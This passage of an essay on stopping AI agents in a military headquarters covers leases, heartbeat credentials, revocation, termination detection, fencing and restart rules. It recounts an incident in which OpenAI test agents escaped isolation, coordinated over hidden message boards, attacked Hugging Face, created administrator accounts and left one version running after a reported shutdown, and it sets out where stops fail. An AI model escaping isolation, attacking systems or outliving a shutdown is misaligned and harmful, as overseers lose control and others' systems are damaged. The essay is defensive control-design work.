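*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases for computers that keep copies of shared files. If one computer crashed, the others had to wait only until its lease ran out. A failure could slow the system down but couldn't leave anybody with an outdated file. Likewise, if the link to an agent breaks, the headquarters should lose some work but not control.

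A small program in the headquarters' command post could send each of the 13 agents a signed renewal every 15 seconds, valid for 60 seconds. Each agent would attach its latest renewal to every request. To stop the agents, the duty officer would switch the program off. But the program would keep sending renewals if the officer fell asleep or everyone had fled, much as the driver's legs kept the pedal down at Waterfall. The program should therefore require the officer to press a button every half hour or so.

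### Where to enforce the expiry

An agent can't reliably enforce its own lease, even if it is willing to. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes how a program can check its lease, find it valid, and then pause while the computer frees unused memory, which has occasionally taken minutes. If the lease ends during the pause, the program resumes and sends its request without noticing. Checking at the last moment doesn't help, because the pause can fall between the check and the request. The network can also delay the request; GitHub's once delayed messages by about 90 seconds. So the service that receives the request has to check the lease on arrival.

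Kleppmann adds a safeguard that needs no clock. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and the service refuses any request with a number lower than the highest it has received. If the headquarters restarts its agents under number 34, a service will refuse late requests under number 33 only once it has received a 34. The restart should therefore deliver the new number to every service before any agent starts work.

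Deochake (2026) built such a check for AI agents in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*. A parent agent signs a heartbeat every few seconds, its sub-agents attach the latest one to their requests, and the service rejects any request whose heartbeat is too old. The service needs only a clock and a stored public key, so the check works even when it is cut off from everything else.

In one trial, Deochake shut down the orchestrator of five working agents. With ordinary one-hour credentials, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the next 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then no more. Deochake also told an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, but the check blocked all ten attempts.

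The headquarters would need a different source for the scheme's heartbeats. In the scheme, the parent agent sends them, but the coordinating agent would have kept sending them because it believed the false report. Deochake assumes that somebody else notices the problem and shuts the parent down. It is safer for the officer's program to send the heartbeats, with the signing key in sealed hardware. Anyone who copied the key could forge heartbeats until the services received a new public key, which requires a working network.

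An agent might also outlive its own lease by starting a sub-agent with a longer one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) prevents this with a rule that no sub-agent's permission may last longer than its parent's.

### The longest possible delay

Suppose the officer switches off the renewals at the worst moment, just after one has gone out. The lease still has its full length *L* to run. The service's clock may be slow by up to ε, in which case the service accepts requests for that much longer. A request that it accepts at the last moment then takes up to *A* to finish. The longest delay is therefore

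*L* + ε + *A* = 60 + 1 + 20 = 81 seconds

That is a third of the four minutes in which the convoy could still have been stopped, not counting the time to notice the problem and radio the drivers. A lease is therefore better as a backup for the stop button than as a replacement. The button takes about ten seconds if its signal gets through. If the signal doesn't get through but every service enforces the lease, the officer still knows that the agents will be off after 81 seconds, without waiting for a confirmation that may never arrive over a bad link.

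Of the three terms, the lease itself is the easiest to control. In a test for *Nexus* (2026), a system that connects agents to tools on different devices, five-second leases lapsed between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after they began, and renewal every two seconds kept the others alive throughout. (These leases governed whether a tool was listed as available, which is a simpler matter than a credential.)

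An agent keeps its access too long if the service's clock runs slow, and is halted too early if the clock runs fast. When Deochake set the service's clock 30 seconds slow, the longest access after a shutdown rose from 40 to 70 seconds. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) avoids comparing two clocks. Each computer counts its lease from the moment it asked for renewal, on a clock that nobody can set back, and subtracts a safety margin. A slow network then shortens the lease instead of extending it. But the counting happens on the computer that runs the agent, so the agent must not be able to interfere with the program that does it.

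The action in progress is the hardest term to limit, because queued orders and timers can outlast the permission behind them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested several ways to stop such actions. A scheduled action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or withdrew the permission. It was blocked when the service also refused the old permission at the moment the action was due to run. In the headquarters, 20 seconds is a realistic figure for *A* only if the message system and the scheduler check the lease again just before they act.

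The faster an agent works, the more harm it can do after someone revokes its permission but before its lease expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) multiplies the agent's request rate by the length of its lease, so an agent that makes 100 requests per unit of time on a 60-unit lease can make 6,000 requests after revocation. A credential limited to 50 uses would allow at most 50, however fast the agent works. Parakhin's simulation matches these figures exactly, but only because it repeats the same arithmetic.

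At their usual 60 requests an hour, the headquarters agents would make one or two requests in 81 seconds, but a runaway loop could make thousands. A limit on uses would restrict a runaway loop, but without a time limit an agent could save its remaining uses for next week. A credential that expires after 60 seconds or five uses, whichever comes first, avoids both problems.

Leases can also be shorter for more dangerous permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Twenty minutes is far too long for permission to turn a convoy, so the headquarters could reasonably allow an hour for looking up fuel stocks but only 60 seconds for issuing orders.

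### False halts and jamming

Leases also halt agents that have done nothing wrong. With a renewal every 15 seconds and a 60-second lease, an agent that misses three in a row has no time for a fourth and halts. Suppose the network loses 5% of renewals, each independently of the others. There are 5,760 attempts a day, so the number of false halts per agent is about

5,760 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 a day

or about nine a day across all 13 agents. If a person has to restart the agent each time, staff will soon ask for a longer lease.

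An enemy can make this much worse by jamming, without breaking into anything or stealing a key. If noise on the link raises the loss to 50%, an agent misses three attempts in a row after an average of only 14 attempts, or three and a half minutes. Within ten minutes, about 96% of the agents will have halted at least once, whereas people talking over the same link would just repeat themselves.

More frequent renewals help a great deal, and they don't lengthen the 81-second delay.

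| Renewal sent every | Misses in a row that halt the agent | Average time to a false halt at 5% loss | At 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 3 | 35 hours | 3.5 minutes |
| 10 s | 5 | 13 months | 10 minutes |
| 5 s | 11 | Practically never | 5.7 hours |

A heartbeat in Deochake's scheme is 168 bytes, so it adds very little traffic. But on a radio link, every transmission can help an enemy find the headquarters.

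The table is optimistic because real losses come in bursts. A restarting router or a jammer that completely blocks the signal can stop every renewal for two minutes. Either one halts all 13 agents within a minute, however often the program tries to renew. Deochake calculates that if two independent paths each lose 1% of heartbeats, both will lose the same heartbeat only once in 10,000 times. But two radio links near the same jammer aren't independent, so the second path should be something like a buried cable.

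Deochake's simulation of random losses is also less reassuring than it looks. At 10% loss, it wrongly denied 0.15% of requests, but Deochake's reasoning predicts only about 0.01%, because a denial takes four missed heartbeats in a row. The difference may come from agents that missed their first heartbeat and so had none to show.

A longer lease would outlast more jamming, but each second added to the lease also adds a second to the longest delay. With a ten-minute lease, the longest delay is 621 seconds, by which time the convoy has long since turned round. An enemy who can keep jamming will outlast any lease short enough to be useful, so the headquarters must also decide what its agents may do after the lease expires.

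### What other systems do when contact is lost

Designers in other fields have made this decision in very different ways.

| System | Default when contact is lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crane or other machine under wireless control | Stops | Standing still is usually safer than moving with nobody in control |
| Small civilian drone | Commonly flies back to its take-off point, or lands | It can't stay in the air for long, and the take-off point was clear when it left |
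| Rocket on a test range | The safety officer destroys it if tracking doesn't return in time | Debris over a cleared area does less harm than a stray rocket over a town |
| US missile submarine | Can't launch without a code from outside | An unauthorised launch would be a catastrophe |
| British missile submarine | The commander can follow sealed orders | An enemy must not be able to prevent retaliation by destroying the government |

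The 2017 edition of IEC 62745, the international standard for wireless controls on machines, already includes a "passive stop". A draft second edition, on which voting closed in February 2026, defines this as a stop caused by the absence of a valid signal, whether the handset is out of range, has a flat battery or suffers interference. The handset can send "neutral" messages that maintain contact without giving a command, so a crane doesn't stop just because its driver is waiting.

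When contact returns, the draft also requires the machine to receive a neutral message before it obeys any command that could be dangerous, and the driver has to act deliberately, for example by releasing the control and pressing it again. Otherwise, a driver who had held the lever down throughout the outage would set the load swinging as soon as the link recovered. *Agent Status Protocol* instead lets any message from an unreachable agent restore its normal status. That is fine for a status display, but a credential service shouldn't copy it. A deliberate stop must also latch, because an expired lease looks the same whether the officer or the network ended it.

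Returning to the take-off point seems a sensible default for a drone, but it usually depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam along with the control link. A drone that has lost both may have to land wherever it is.

US launch-safety analysts have traditionally calculated in advance how quickly a rocket could leave its planned path and endanger people. This is the rocket's process safety time. If tracking fails, the safety officer has that long to restore tracking before destroying the rocket, so a brief dropout needn't end the flight. The headquarters could use the same method to set the length of its leases for each kind of action.

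The American and British submarine rules resolve the always/never dilemma in opposite directions. Under the Department of Defense's rules, American missiles stay locked when a submarine receives no message. A British prime minister writes each submarine's commander a letter to open if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may order retaliation or forbid it, so British submarines must be able to act when cut off, but they don't necessarily have to act.

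The British arrangement is a weak precedent for letting an agent continue alone. A submarine has a trained crew, who may have days to find out whether the silence means their government no longer exists or an aerial has broken. An agent that loses contact may have only the sensor that already gave it false information.

### Halt, continue, or do less

Halting works best when people can take over the agent's work, such as reserving fuel. Staff also know that the cut-off agents are doing nothing. Deochake recommends halting wherever a rogue agent could do irreversible harm, but acknowledges that a freeze after 40 seconds of lost heartbeats is unacceptable for critical work.

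Air defence is the best case for continuing to operate after contact is lost. An enemy is likely to jam communications while firing missiles, so the lease may run out just when the battery is most needed. If losing contact switches the battery off, the enemy can disable it with a radio transmitter. But a crew at the battery can renew the lease over a cable a few metres long, which is much harder to jam than a link to a distant headquarters. Only a battery with no people nearby still faces the full dilemma. Its commander would have to set limits beforehand, such as allowing it to fire only at incoming missiles, inside a fixed area and for no more than an hour.

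US weapons policy falls between halting and continuing. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle not choose new targets after losing contact, but it could still engage targets that an authorised person had already selected. The department's later *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires a system that cannot complete an engagement as intended to end it or get further input from an operator. The 2012 rule depends on who approved the action, so the weapon may carry out an irreversible strike on a target a person chose, even though that person can no longer call it off if a bus pulls up beside the target.

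Sahoo proposes a limit based on reversibility instead. Agents report their state at scheduled checkpoints, and one that misses a checkpoint may take only reversible actions until it is back in contact. This suits surveillance drones on a poor link, since short dropouts are common and most of the work is watching and reporting. In Sahoo's scenario the checkpoints are 15 minutes apart, so an agent cut off just after one could act freely for nearly 15 minutes, much longer than the convoy allows. Another weakness, shared with Sahoo's irreversibility budget, is that somebody has to judge correctly which actions can be undone.

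Each service checks the lease, so the headquarters can choose a different default for each one when the lease expires. The message system could refuse all new orders from agents, the supply database could still answer their questions, and the drone-tasking service could let them point cameras but not move a drone off its watch post. If jamming caused the lease to expire, the agents could no longer send convoys anywhere, but the drone would keep watching the bridge.

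## Stopping many agents at once

A lease ends an agent's access at every service that checks the lease. But agents pass on parts of their work, and some of it can end up in places that never check a lease. Stopping one agent may then leave most of the activity running.

### Where the work goes

Suppose that at 02:17 the duty officer halts only the coordinating agent, because that agent accepted the false report of an armoured column. Its credential stops working, and the orchestrator stops running its model.

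The 12 sub-agents keep running. Each has its own loop, instructions and credential, and a program doesn't normally end just because the program that started it has ended. The sub-agent in charge of the convoy keeps sending directions to the drivers. When it finishes, it tries to report to a coordinator that is no longer running, and may keep trying all night. If it has started agents of its own, those keep running too.

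Some of the work can continue without an agent, because the two orders due at 02:30 and the hourly fuel reservation are already in other systems. An agent can also leave behind a script that runs after the agent has stopped. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe automated "trip-wires" that agents set up during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to send information to other agents once the agent that set them was no longer running. A sub-agent in the headquarters might do the same for a legitimate reason, such as passing on its unfinished tasks if it stops responding.

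Stopping an agent can cause a copy to start on another machine. Many headquarters keep a standby server in another building, which takes over when the main one fails. If the standby only checks whether the coordinating agent is responding, it can't distinguish a deliberate halt from a crash. At 02:18 the standby starts a second coordinating agent from the last saved memory, which still contains the armoured column.

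Deleting an order from the service that first received it doesn't delete any copies already passed to other services. By 02:17 the message system has sent the turn-back order to the convoy's radios, the supply database has sent the reservation to the depot's loading schedule, and the drone has stored its new route on board.

Other organisations' agents may have reacted as well. Say an allied headquarters has an agent that watches the shared supply database. It detects the sudden demand for fuel and brings forward its own delivery, which puts six tankers on the road. The duty officer can't revoke that agent's credential and has to telephone someone who can.

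### The chance that everything stops

Leave out the coordinating agent and count only the 12 sub-agents. Each has to stop in four places: its own loop and the three services it uses. That makes 48 points. If each stop succeeds 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.999⁴⁸ ≈ 0.95

so about one stop in 21 leaves something running. With 1,200 agents and only one point each, the chance is

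0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

With four points each, it is below 1%.

On average only 1.2 of the 1,200 agents survive, which sounds tolerable. Whether it is depends on what a survivor can do. An agent that can only read weather reports is harmless, but one that can start other agents may rebuild the group. (At Knight Capital, one faulty server out of eight was enough to begin the losses.)

The table shows how far other arrangements improve the odds.

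| Arrangement | All 48 points stop | All 1,200 points stop |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each point | 95.3% | 30.1% |
| Two attempts, if every failure is temporary | 99.995% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited attempts, if one failure in ten is permanent | 99.5% | 88.7% |
| One gateway that all requests pass through | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The gateway and one attempt at each point | 99.995% | 99.9% |

Retries work extremely well against lost messages, but they don't help when a service doesn't recognise the stop command or when nobody knows that a copy of an agent exists. If only a tenth of failures are permanent like these, no number of retries will raise the chance of stopping all 1,200 agents above 89%. Finding the permanent failures in an exercise is therefore more useful than adding a fifth or sixth retry.

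A shared gateway, or choke point, is equally likely to work however many agents are behind it, but when it fails, all of them keep running. With 1,200 agents and one failure in a thousand attempts, the average number of survivors is still 1.2. The gateway replaces frequent small failures with rare total ones. This is better when a single survivor could restart the rest, but less clearly so when the agents operate independently.

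The headquarters' agents already have to go through the message, supply and drone services to affect convoys, fuel and drones. If each service can block all agent requests on command, the officer needs three stops to work instead of 48, and the chance that all of them work rises to 99.7%. This assumes that the services can distinguish agents' requests from people's and that the agents have no other tools.

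If common-cause failures make the 48 points tend to fail together, the chance of a complete stop is above 95%, but an incomplete stop leaves far more agents running than it would if the points failed independently.

### What distributed computing can promise

Computer scientists have worked on related problems since the 1970s, and several of their results set firm limits on what a stop can guarantee.

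The **two generals problem** concerns two armies on opposite sides of an enemy valley. They win only if they attack together, and any messenger between them may be captured. No exchange of messages can guarantee that they attack together. Suppose some plan did guarantee it, and consider the plan that needs the fewest messages. If it uses any messages, the last one may be lost, so the plan must work without it. Dropping that message would give a shorter plan, so the shortest plan must use no messages at all. But two generals who never communicate can't agree on a time.

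Suppose the two 02:30 orders at the headquarters are again a linked pair, one sending a convoy to a depot and the other warning the depot's guards. Two radio stations hold one order each, and the officer wants either both stations or neither to withdraw their orders. Nothing can guarantee this over a link that may lose any message.

The officer can still deliver a stop despite this result. If each message gets through 95% of the time, the chance that five attempts all fail is about one in three million, and a reply proves to the officer that the station has acted. But the officer can't guarantee that two distant actions happen together. Designers should therefore avoid stops that are safe only if two places act at once. In this example, a single station could hold both orders.

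A second limit applies to voting. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of machines will reach agreement if messages may take any length of time and even one machine may crash. This holds even if every message eventually arrives, because the other machines can't distinguish a crashed machine from a very slow one and so can't determine whether to keep waiting.

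Despite the **Fischer, Lynch and Paterson result**, real systems nearly always agree within moments by using time limits or random choices, but they may stall on a bad enough network. Suppose the headquarters' credential service runs on five machines, and a majority must agree before a revocation takes effect. Jamming could then delay the stop for as long as the jamming lasts. It is safer for each machine to start refusing the agents' requests as soon as it receives a genuine stop, without waiting for the others. For a few seconds some machines will refuse requests that others still accept, which does no extra harm. But one machine that resumed by itself would undo the stop, so a restart can wait for the majority vote.

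After the agents are told to finish, someone has to check that they have. Checking them one at a time doesn't work, because an agent can receive a new task after its check. For example, suppose the officer's program checks sub-agent 3 and finds it idle. Sub-agent 9 then sends sub-agent 3 a task and becomes idle before its own check. The program finds all 12 sub-agents idle even though sub-agent 3 is working again.

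Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution to this problem, known as **termination detection**, in 1980. Every message that hands over work requires a receipt. An idle agent that receives work holds back the receipt for that message until it is idle again and has receipts for everything it has sent. It sends receipts immediately for any messages that arrive in the meantime. If the officer's program starts the coordinating agent, which starts sub-agent 9, which gives work to sub-agent 3, then sub-agent 3 returns its receipt first, followed by sub-agent 9 and then the coordinating agent. When the officer's program has all its receipts, no work remains anywhere in the tree.

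This method detects that work has ended but doesn't end it. If an agent crashes, its receipt never arrives and the officer waits indefinitely, though this at least errs on the side of safety. The orchestrator should issue the receipts, since a model might report that it had finished when it hadn't. Receipts also don't track work that agents pass along by some other route. If sub-agent 9 leaves a note in the supply database and sub-agent 3 acts on it, the officer can have every receipt while sub-agent 3 is still working.

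The officer also needs a list of what the agents left behind, but the services can't all be examined at the same instant. Suppose the supply database is sending a fuel request to the message system at 02:18. An inspector who reads the database just after the request leaves, and the message system just before it arrives, will find the request in neither.

K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport's 1985 method for **consistent snapshots** avoids this. One service records its state and sends a marker to the others. Each service that receives a marker for the first time records its state and sends markers onwards. It then records any messages that arrive on each of its other links until a marker comes through that link. Those messages were in transit, so the missing fuel request appears among them. The method requires links that deliver every message in order.

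The resulting snapshot may not match the system's state at any single moment, but it shows a state the system could have passed through. That is enough to establish any condition that, once true, stays true. If the snapshot contains no running agents, no tasks in transit and no timers, the activity is over, provided that nothing outside can restart it. A snapshot of agents that are still working is out of date by the time anybody reads it, so the officer should revoke first and take the inventory afterwards.

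That leaves the machine that doesn't answer. In a cluster, which is a group of servers that can stand in for each other, a replacement mustn't take over while the silent server might still be writing to the shared disk. The cluster therefore cuts off the silent server's power or blocks its access to the disk before the replacement starts. Engineers call this **fencing**. (Kleppmann's numbered leases do the same job by making a service refuse old numbers.)

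Suppose the server that runs four of the sub-agents doesn't respond at 02:17. It may have crashed, or it may have lost its link to the officer but not to the drone-tasking service. Nobody needs to find out which, because the network switch blocks the server and all three services refuse its requests. The four agents then can't act even if they are still running. If the server was healthy, the headquarters loses a little work. But fencing has to cover everything the server can reach, and it can't affect orders that have already been sent.

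### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The largest known case of stopping many agents began during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

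OpenAI passed up an early chance to halt the test and later lifted a partial halt too soon. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity behind it to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on-call responders advised against stopping the run because they thought it unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. The leaders of the response had approved the restart without addressing how the agents were coordinating, because they hadn't understood the importance of the first board.

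The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. The company's defenders closed the way in, removed the intruders' footholds, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the stolen credentials. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face later recovered, at 14:14 UTC |
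| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 | An alarm at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC; staff begin stopping test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks the test completely |
| 23 | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has shut down |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
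| 29 | Staff find one more version from the same family running and shut it down |

The time on 13 July comes from Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore traced the attack to its own agents four days after the disclosure, but a week after the last recorded action. It found out partly by luck. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among its agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

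Hugging Face could stop the intrusion without knowing its source because it controlled the systems under attack. But this kind of stop protects only one target. Agents at OpenAI were still active on 19 July, when they took control of parts of the company's own research systems. Some of them ran on a different model and regained administrator access with material earlier agents had left behind. The cleanup removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

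It is unclear how much the defenders contributed to the halt. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July because many runs had ended, including those of every main coordinator they identified. The agents had also found little that helped them. Without the defenders, the attack might have faded anyway, or a new batch of agents might have resumed it. The investigation's scope ended on 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the later shutdown.

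The version found on 29 July is the most useful detail for anyone designing a stop. Staff at one of the best-equipped AI companies, with the whole company mobilised, reported a complete shutdown and were wrong for six days. Retries can't fix this kind of permanent failure, because nobody can retry a stop on a machine that isn't on the list of machines to stop.

OpenAI is building tools that would let responders halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task. It expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Thirty minutes would have been quick enough in July, but it is far too slow for a convoy with a four-minute deadline. OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the run continued after an alarm on 27 June, so the rule about pausing probably matters more than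 the earlier warning.

Feldgoise and colleagues write that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader switches and more coordination between the switches' owners. In July, those owners were two companies, and each had half of the evidence.

### When one halt disturbs the rest

Railways have dealt with a related problem since the nineteenth century. Stopping protects a train from its own fault but exposes it to a collision with the train behind. Perez traces how the rules developed. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book sent the guard of a stopped train back along the track for at least three-quarters of a mile, fixing detonators to the rail on the way. These small charges exploded under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Drivers,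 guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction all carried detonators, so whoever found the danger could warn trains without first finding a signalman.

As trains became faster, guards would have had to walk too far. One replacement for the walk is a short wire that a crew member clips across both rails. The signalling system then registers the section as occupied and turns the signals behind it to danger without anyone having to decide.

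The headquarters could do the equivalent. When the credential service revokes a sub-agent's credentials, the three services would automatically mark the convoy, fuel and drone it was handling as "halted by order" and refuse other agents' requests to change them until a person lifts the mark. The allied headquarters' agent would find the same mark in the shared database, but it would be up to the allies to make their agent respect it.

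Passenger alarms on trains show why people need to be told that a stop has worked. On current British trains, an alarm pulled between stations usually alerts the driver, who can continue to a platform where passengers can get out safely. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. They could see no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. If the duty officer halts the agents and tells nobody, units that stop receiving orders may improvise similarly.

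Stopping one part of a system can also release another part that it was restraining. Earlier in 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. When its locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, so their pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. In the headquarters, the coordinating agent may be keeping two convoys from entering the same narrow road from opposite ends. If the officer halts only that agent, both convoys could enter the road.

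Unlike trains, agents can react to each other's halts, and a group may treat a halted member as a fault to repair. If the officer stops only the sub-agent that moved the drone, the coordinating agent gets no reply from it and gives the task to another sub-agent, so the drone keeps flying away from the bridge. The coordinator's job includes replacing failed workers, so this can happen without any agent resisting the stop. During the July attack, agents built automated monitors that alerted the group when resets had interrupted its members. The same monitors would have reported a shutdown, though nothing suggests that the agents built them to defeat one.

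Telling the coordinating agent that the halt was deliberate might help, but a message alone doesn't enforce the halt. The drone-tasking service should block any agent from moving that drone. Blocking the task by name would be weaker, since an agent could describe the same movement as a new task.

The credential service should stop issuing credentials to new agents before it revokes the existing ones, or at the same moment. Otherwise, new agents can start faster than an officer can stop them. Suppose the officer revokes one agent every five seconds, or 12 a minute, while every running agent starts a new one each minute. If 13 agents are running, they start 13 more in a minute, so the officer never catches up.

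Sahoo describes a worse possibility called "cascade severance". One compromised agent in a group behaves strangely. Its peers respond defensively, for example by trusting outside messages less, and so become harder to correct. Their behavior then seems strange too, so more agents become defensive. The commander loses control of the whole group, even though each response may be sensible by itself.

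Simple arithmetic shows when this would spread. Let *r* be the average number of other agents that each uncontrollable agent makes uncontrollable. In a large group, the total from one compromised agent is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is below 1

The total is two agents when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the cascade can reach every agent. Sahoo gives no estimate of *r*, and nobody appears to have measured it. Sahoo's drone scenario counts all eight agents as coherent throughout, so it doesn't test this failure even in theory.

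Sahoo's main remedy is to have agents report odd behaviour to an operator instead of defending themselves against it, which should lower *r*. If too few agents remain responsive, the operator sends small test corrections to find out which ones still obey. The operator then isolates the unresponsive agents, regroups the others and tries to recover the isolated ones, starting with the riskiest. The alarm sounds when fewer than 70% of the group are under control. For the 13 headquarters agents, it would sound only once four were out of control, which seems late if control is being lost in a cascade. An agent that fails the test may only be slow, but waiting to find out would give the cascade time to spread, so it is better to isolate it immediately.

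### Remedies and the need to survive

Command networks must keep working after an attack destroys parts of them, so they use several routes, spare headquarters and stored messages that go out when a link recovers. Each of these features also helps unwanted activity survive a stop, so an army may not be able to use the remedies that would suit an office.

A registry of running agents reduces survivability the least. It would record each agent's location, owner, credentials and pending orders, and which agent started it. A voluntary list would soon be incomplete, especially when 3 million people can build agents, so the credential service should refuse access to any unregistered agent. It should also give each agent a separate credential so that staff can single it out. A stolen registry would reveal much about the headquarters' plans, and an intruder who could alter it could hide an agent.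 Copies at two or three sites would protect the registry against bombing, and the services could keep refusing revoked agents even if every copy were lost.

Limits on delegation keep the number of agents small enough that they can all be stopped. If each agent may start 12 others, each level of delegation can have 12 times as many agents as the level above it. The table assumes that each agent has one stopping point, with a 99.9% chance of working.

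| Levels of sub-agents | Total agents | Chance that all stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 157 | 85.5% |
| 3 | 1,885 | 15.2% |

A limit of one level hardly restricts routine work, though a headquarters that had to plan an evacuation overnight might want more levels. The limit doesn't prevent agents from recruiting others that already exist. In a sample of 30 agents from the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work originating with a single self-appointed coordinator, which had started none of them. The remedy therefore also includes blocking unapproved channels between agents.

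With inherited expiry, a sub-agent's lease can't outlast its parent's, so sub-agents that survive a stop still lose their access, even if nobody can find them. This is the only remedy here that would have dealt with the forgotten version at OpenAI without anyone remembering it. It is also the easiest for an enemy to turn against the headquarters, by jamming the lease renewals.

Choke points seem to conflict most directly with survivability, because an enemy who destroys the only gateway halts every agent behind it. But a headquarters can have a few gateways. Suppose each gateway has an 80% chance of surviving an attack, any one surviving gateway can carry the agents' work, and a stop succeeds at each gateway 99.9% of the time.

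| Gateways | Agents can still work after the attack | Stop works at every gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 99.5% |

Using three gateways greatly improves survival and reduces stopping power very little, so the conflict between the two is smaller than it first appears. The figures are optimistic in one respect, because an attack may leave a gateway working but cut it off from the duty officer. This again raises the question of whether to halt or continue when contact is lost. Putting a trained person with a stop button at each gateway solves this where there are enough people.

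People at the headquarters must be able to send orders after an attack, but most agents only make that work faster. Gateways that lose contact can therefore keep carrying people's messages while refusing agents' requests. Likewise, the standby server in the other building should restart the message system automatically but leave the agents off until a person starts them.

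## Who may stop an agent, who may restart it, and what the rules require

If the agents stay off until a person restarts them, the headquarters has to decide who may stop them and who may restart them. Stopping and restarting need different rules, because a needless stop usually does much less harm than a mistaken restart.

### One person to stop, two to restart

Suppose the duty officer thinks there is a chance *p* that the agents are doing something dangerous. A needless stop costs *F*, and leaving a real danger running costs *M*. Stopping is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

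*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For supply agents, a needless stop might mean an hour of slower work by hand, while a missed danger might do 20 times as much harm. The officer should then stop the agents if the chance of danger seems to be about 5% or more. A colleague could easily disagree at that level of doubt, and the convoy would keep moving while they argued.

Suppose two officers each recognise a real danger in time nine times out of ten, independently of each other. They catch 99% of dangers if either may stop the agents, but only 81% if both must agree. Letting either officer stop the agents also causes nearly twice as many needless stops as one officer acting alone, which is tolerable only if the safe state is a good one. Restarts are safer when both must agree. If each officer would wrongly approve a restart one time in ten, requiring both approvals cuts the mistakes to one in a hundred.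 Two tired people in the same room aren't independent, so the true figures are less clear-cut.

The two people who approve a restart should be the duty officer, who knows the operation, and someone from the software staff, who knows what the agents still have in memory. As with the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, a second approval adds little if the person giving it doesn't understand the task.

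Restarting an agent also requires evidence that the cause of the stop is gone. Perez describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The agency lifted the ban 20 months later, and each aircraft needed a set of corrections before it could fly again. The return required proof that the risk was gone, but the accident investigation didn't have to be finished.

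Once the headquarters staff have isolated the sensor and cleared up what the agents left behind, the staff could replay that night's messages in a sandbox to check whether the agents try to turn the convoy again. For the first hours after the restart, the staff could let the agents only look things up, and restore permission to move convoys last. If nobody has found the cause by morning, the agents can come back without the permission they misused.

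Requiring people to sign off on a restart achieves little if they lack evidence. OpenAI's leaders approved the restart of 7 July 2026 without understanding the message board the agents had built, and a second approval from someone equally uninformed wouldn't have helped.

### When a junior operator can switch off a defence

Commanders answer for the defence of their bases, and they are right to resist letting anyone stop the agent that assigns interceptors. A frightened private, or one paid by the enemy, could switch it off while missiles are on their way. A needless stop might then do as much harm as a missed danger, and the formula puts the threshold for stopping at 50% instead of 5%. This argument doesn't apply to agents that reserve fuel.

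People do misuse stops. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, according to Perez.

After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Federal law gives a worker who sees the danger only the right to refuse dangerous work. Under the California rule, a worker's warning reaches someone who can order a shutdown, though that person may still ignore it.

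A headquarters could go further by matching each person's power to the harm that a needless stop would do.

| Person | What they may do alone |
|---|---|
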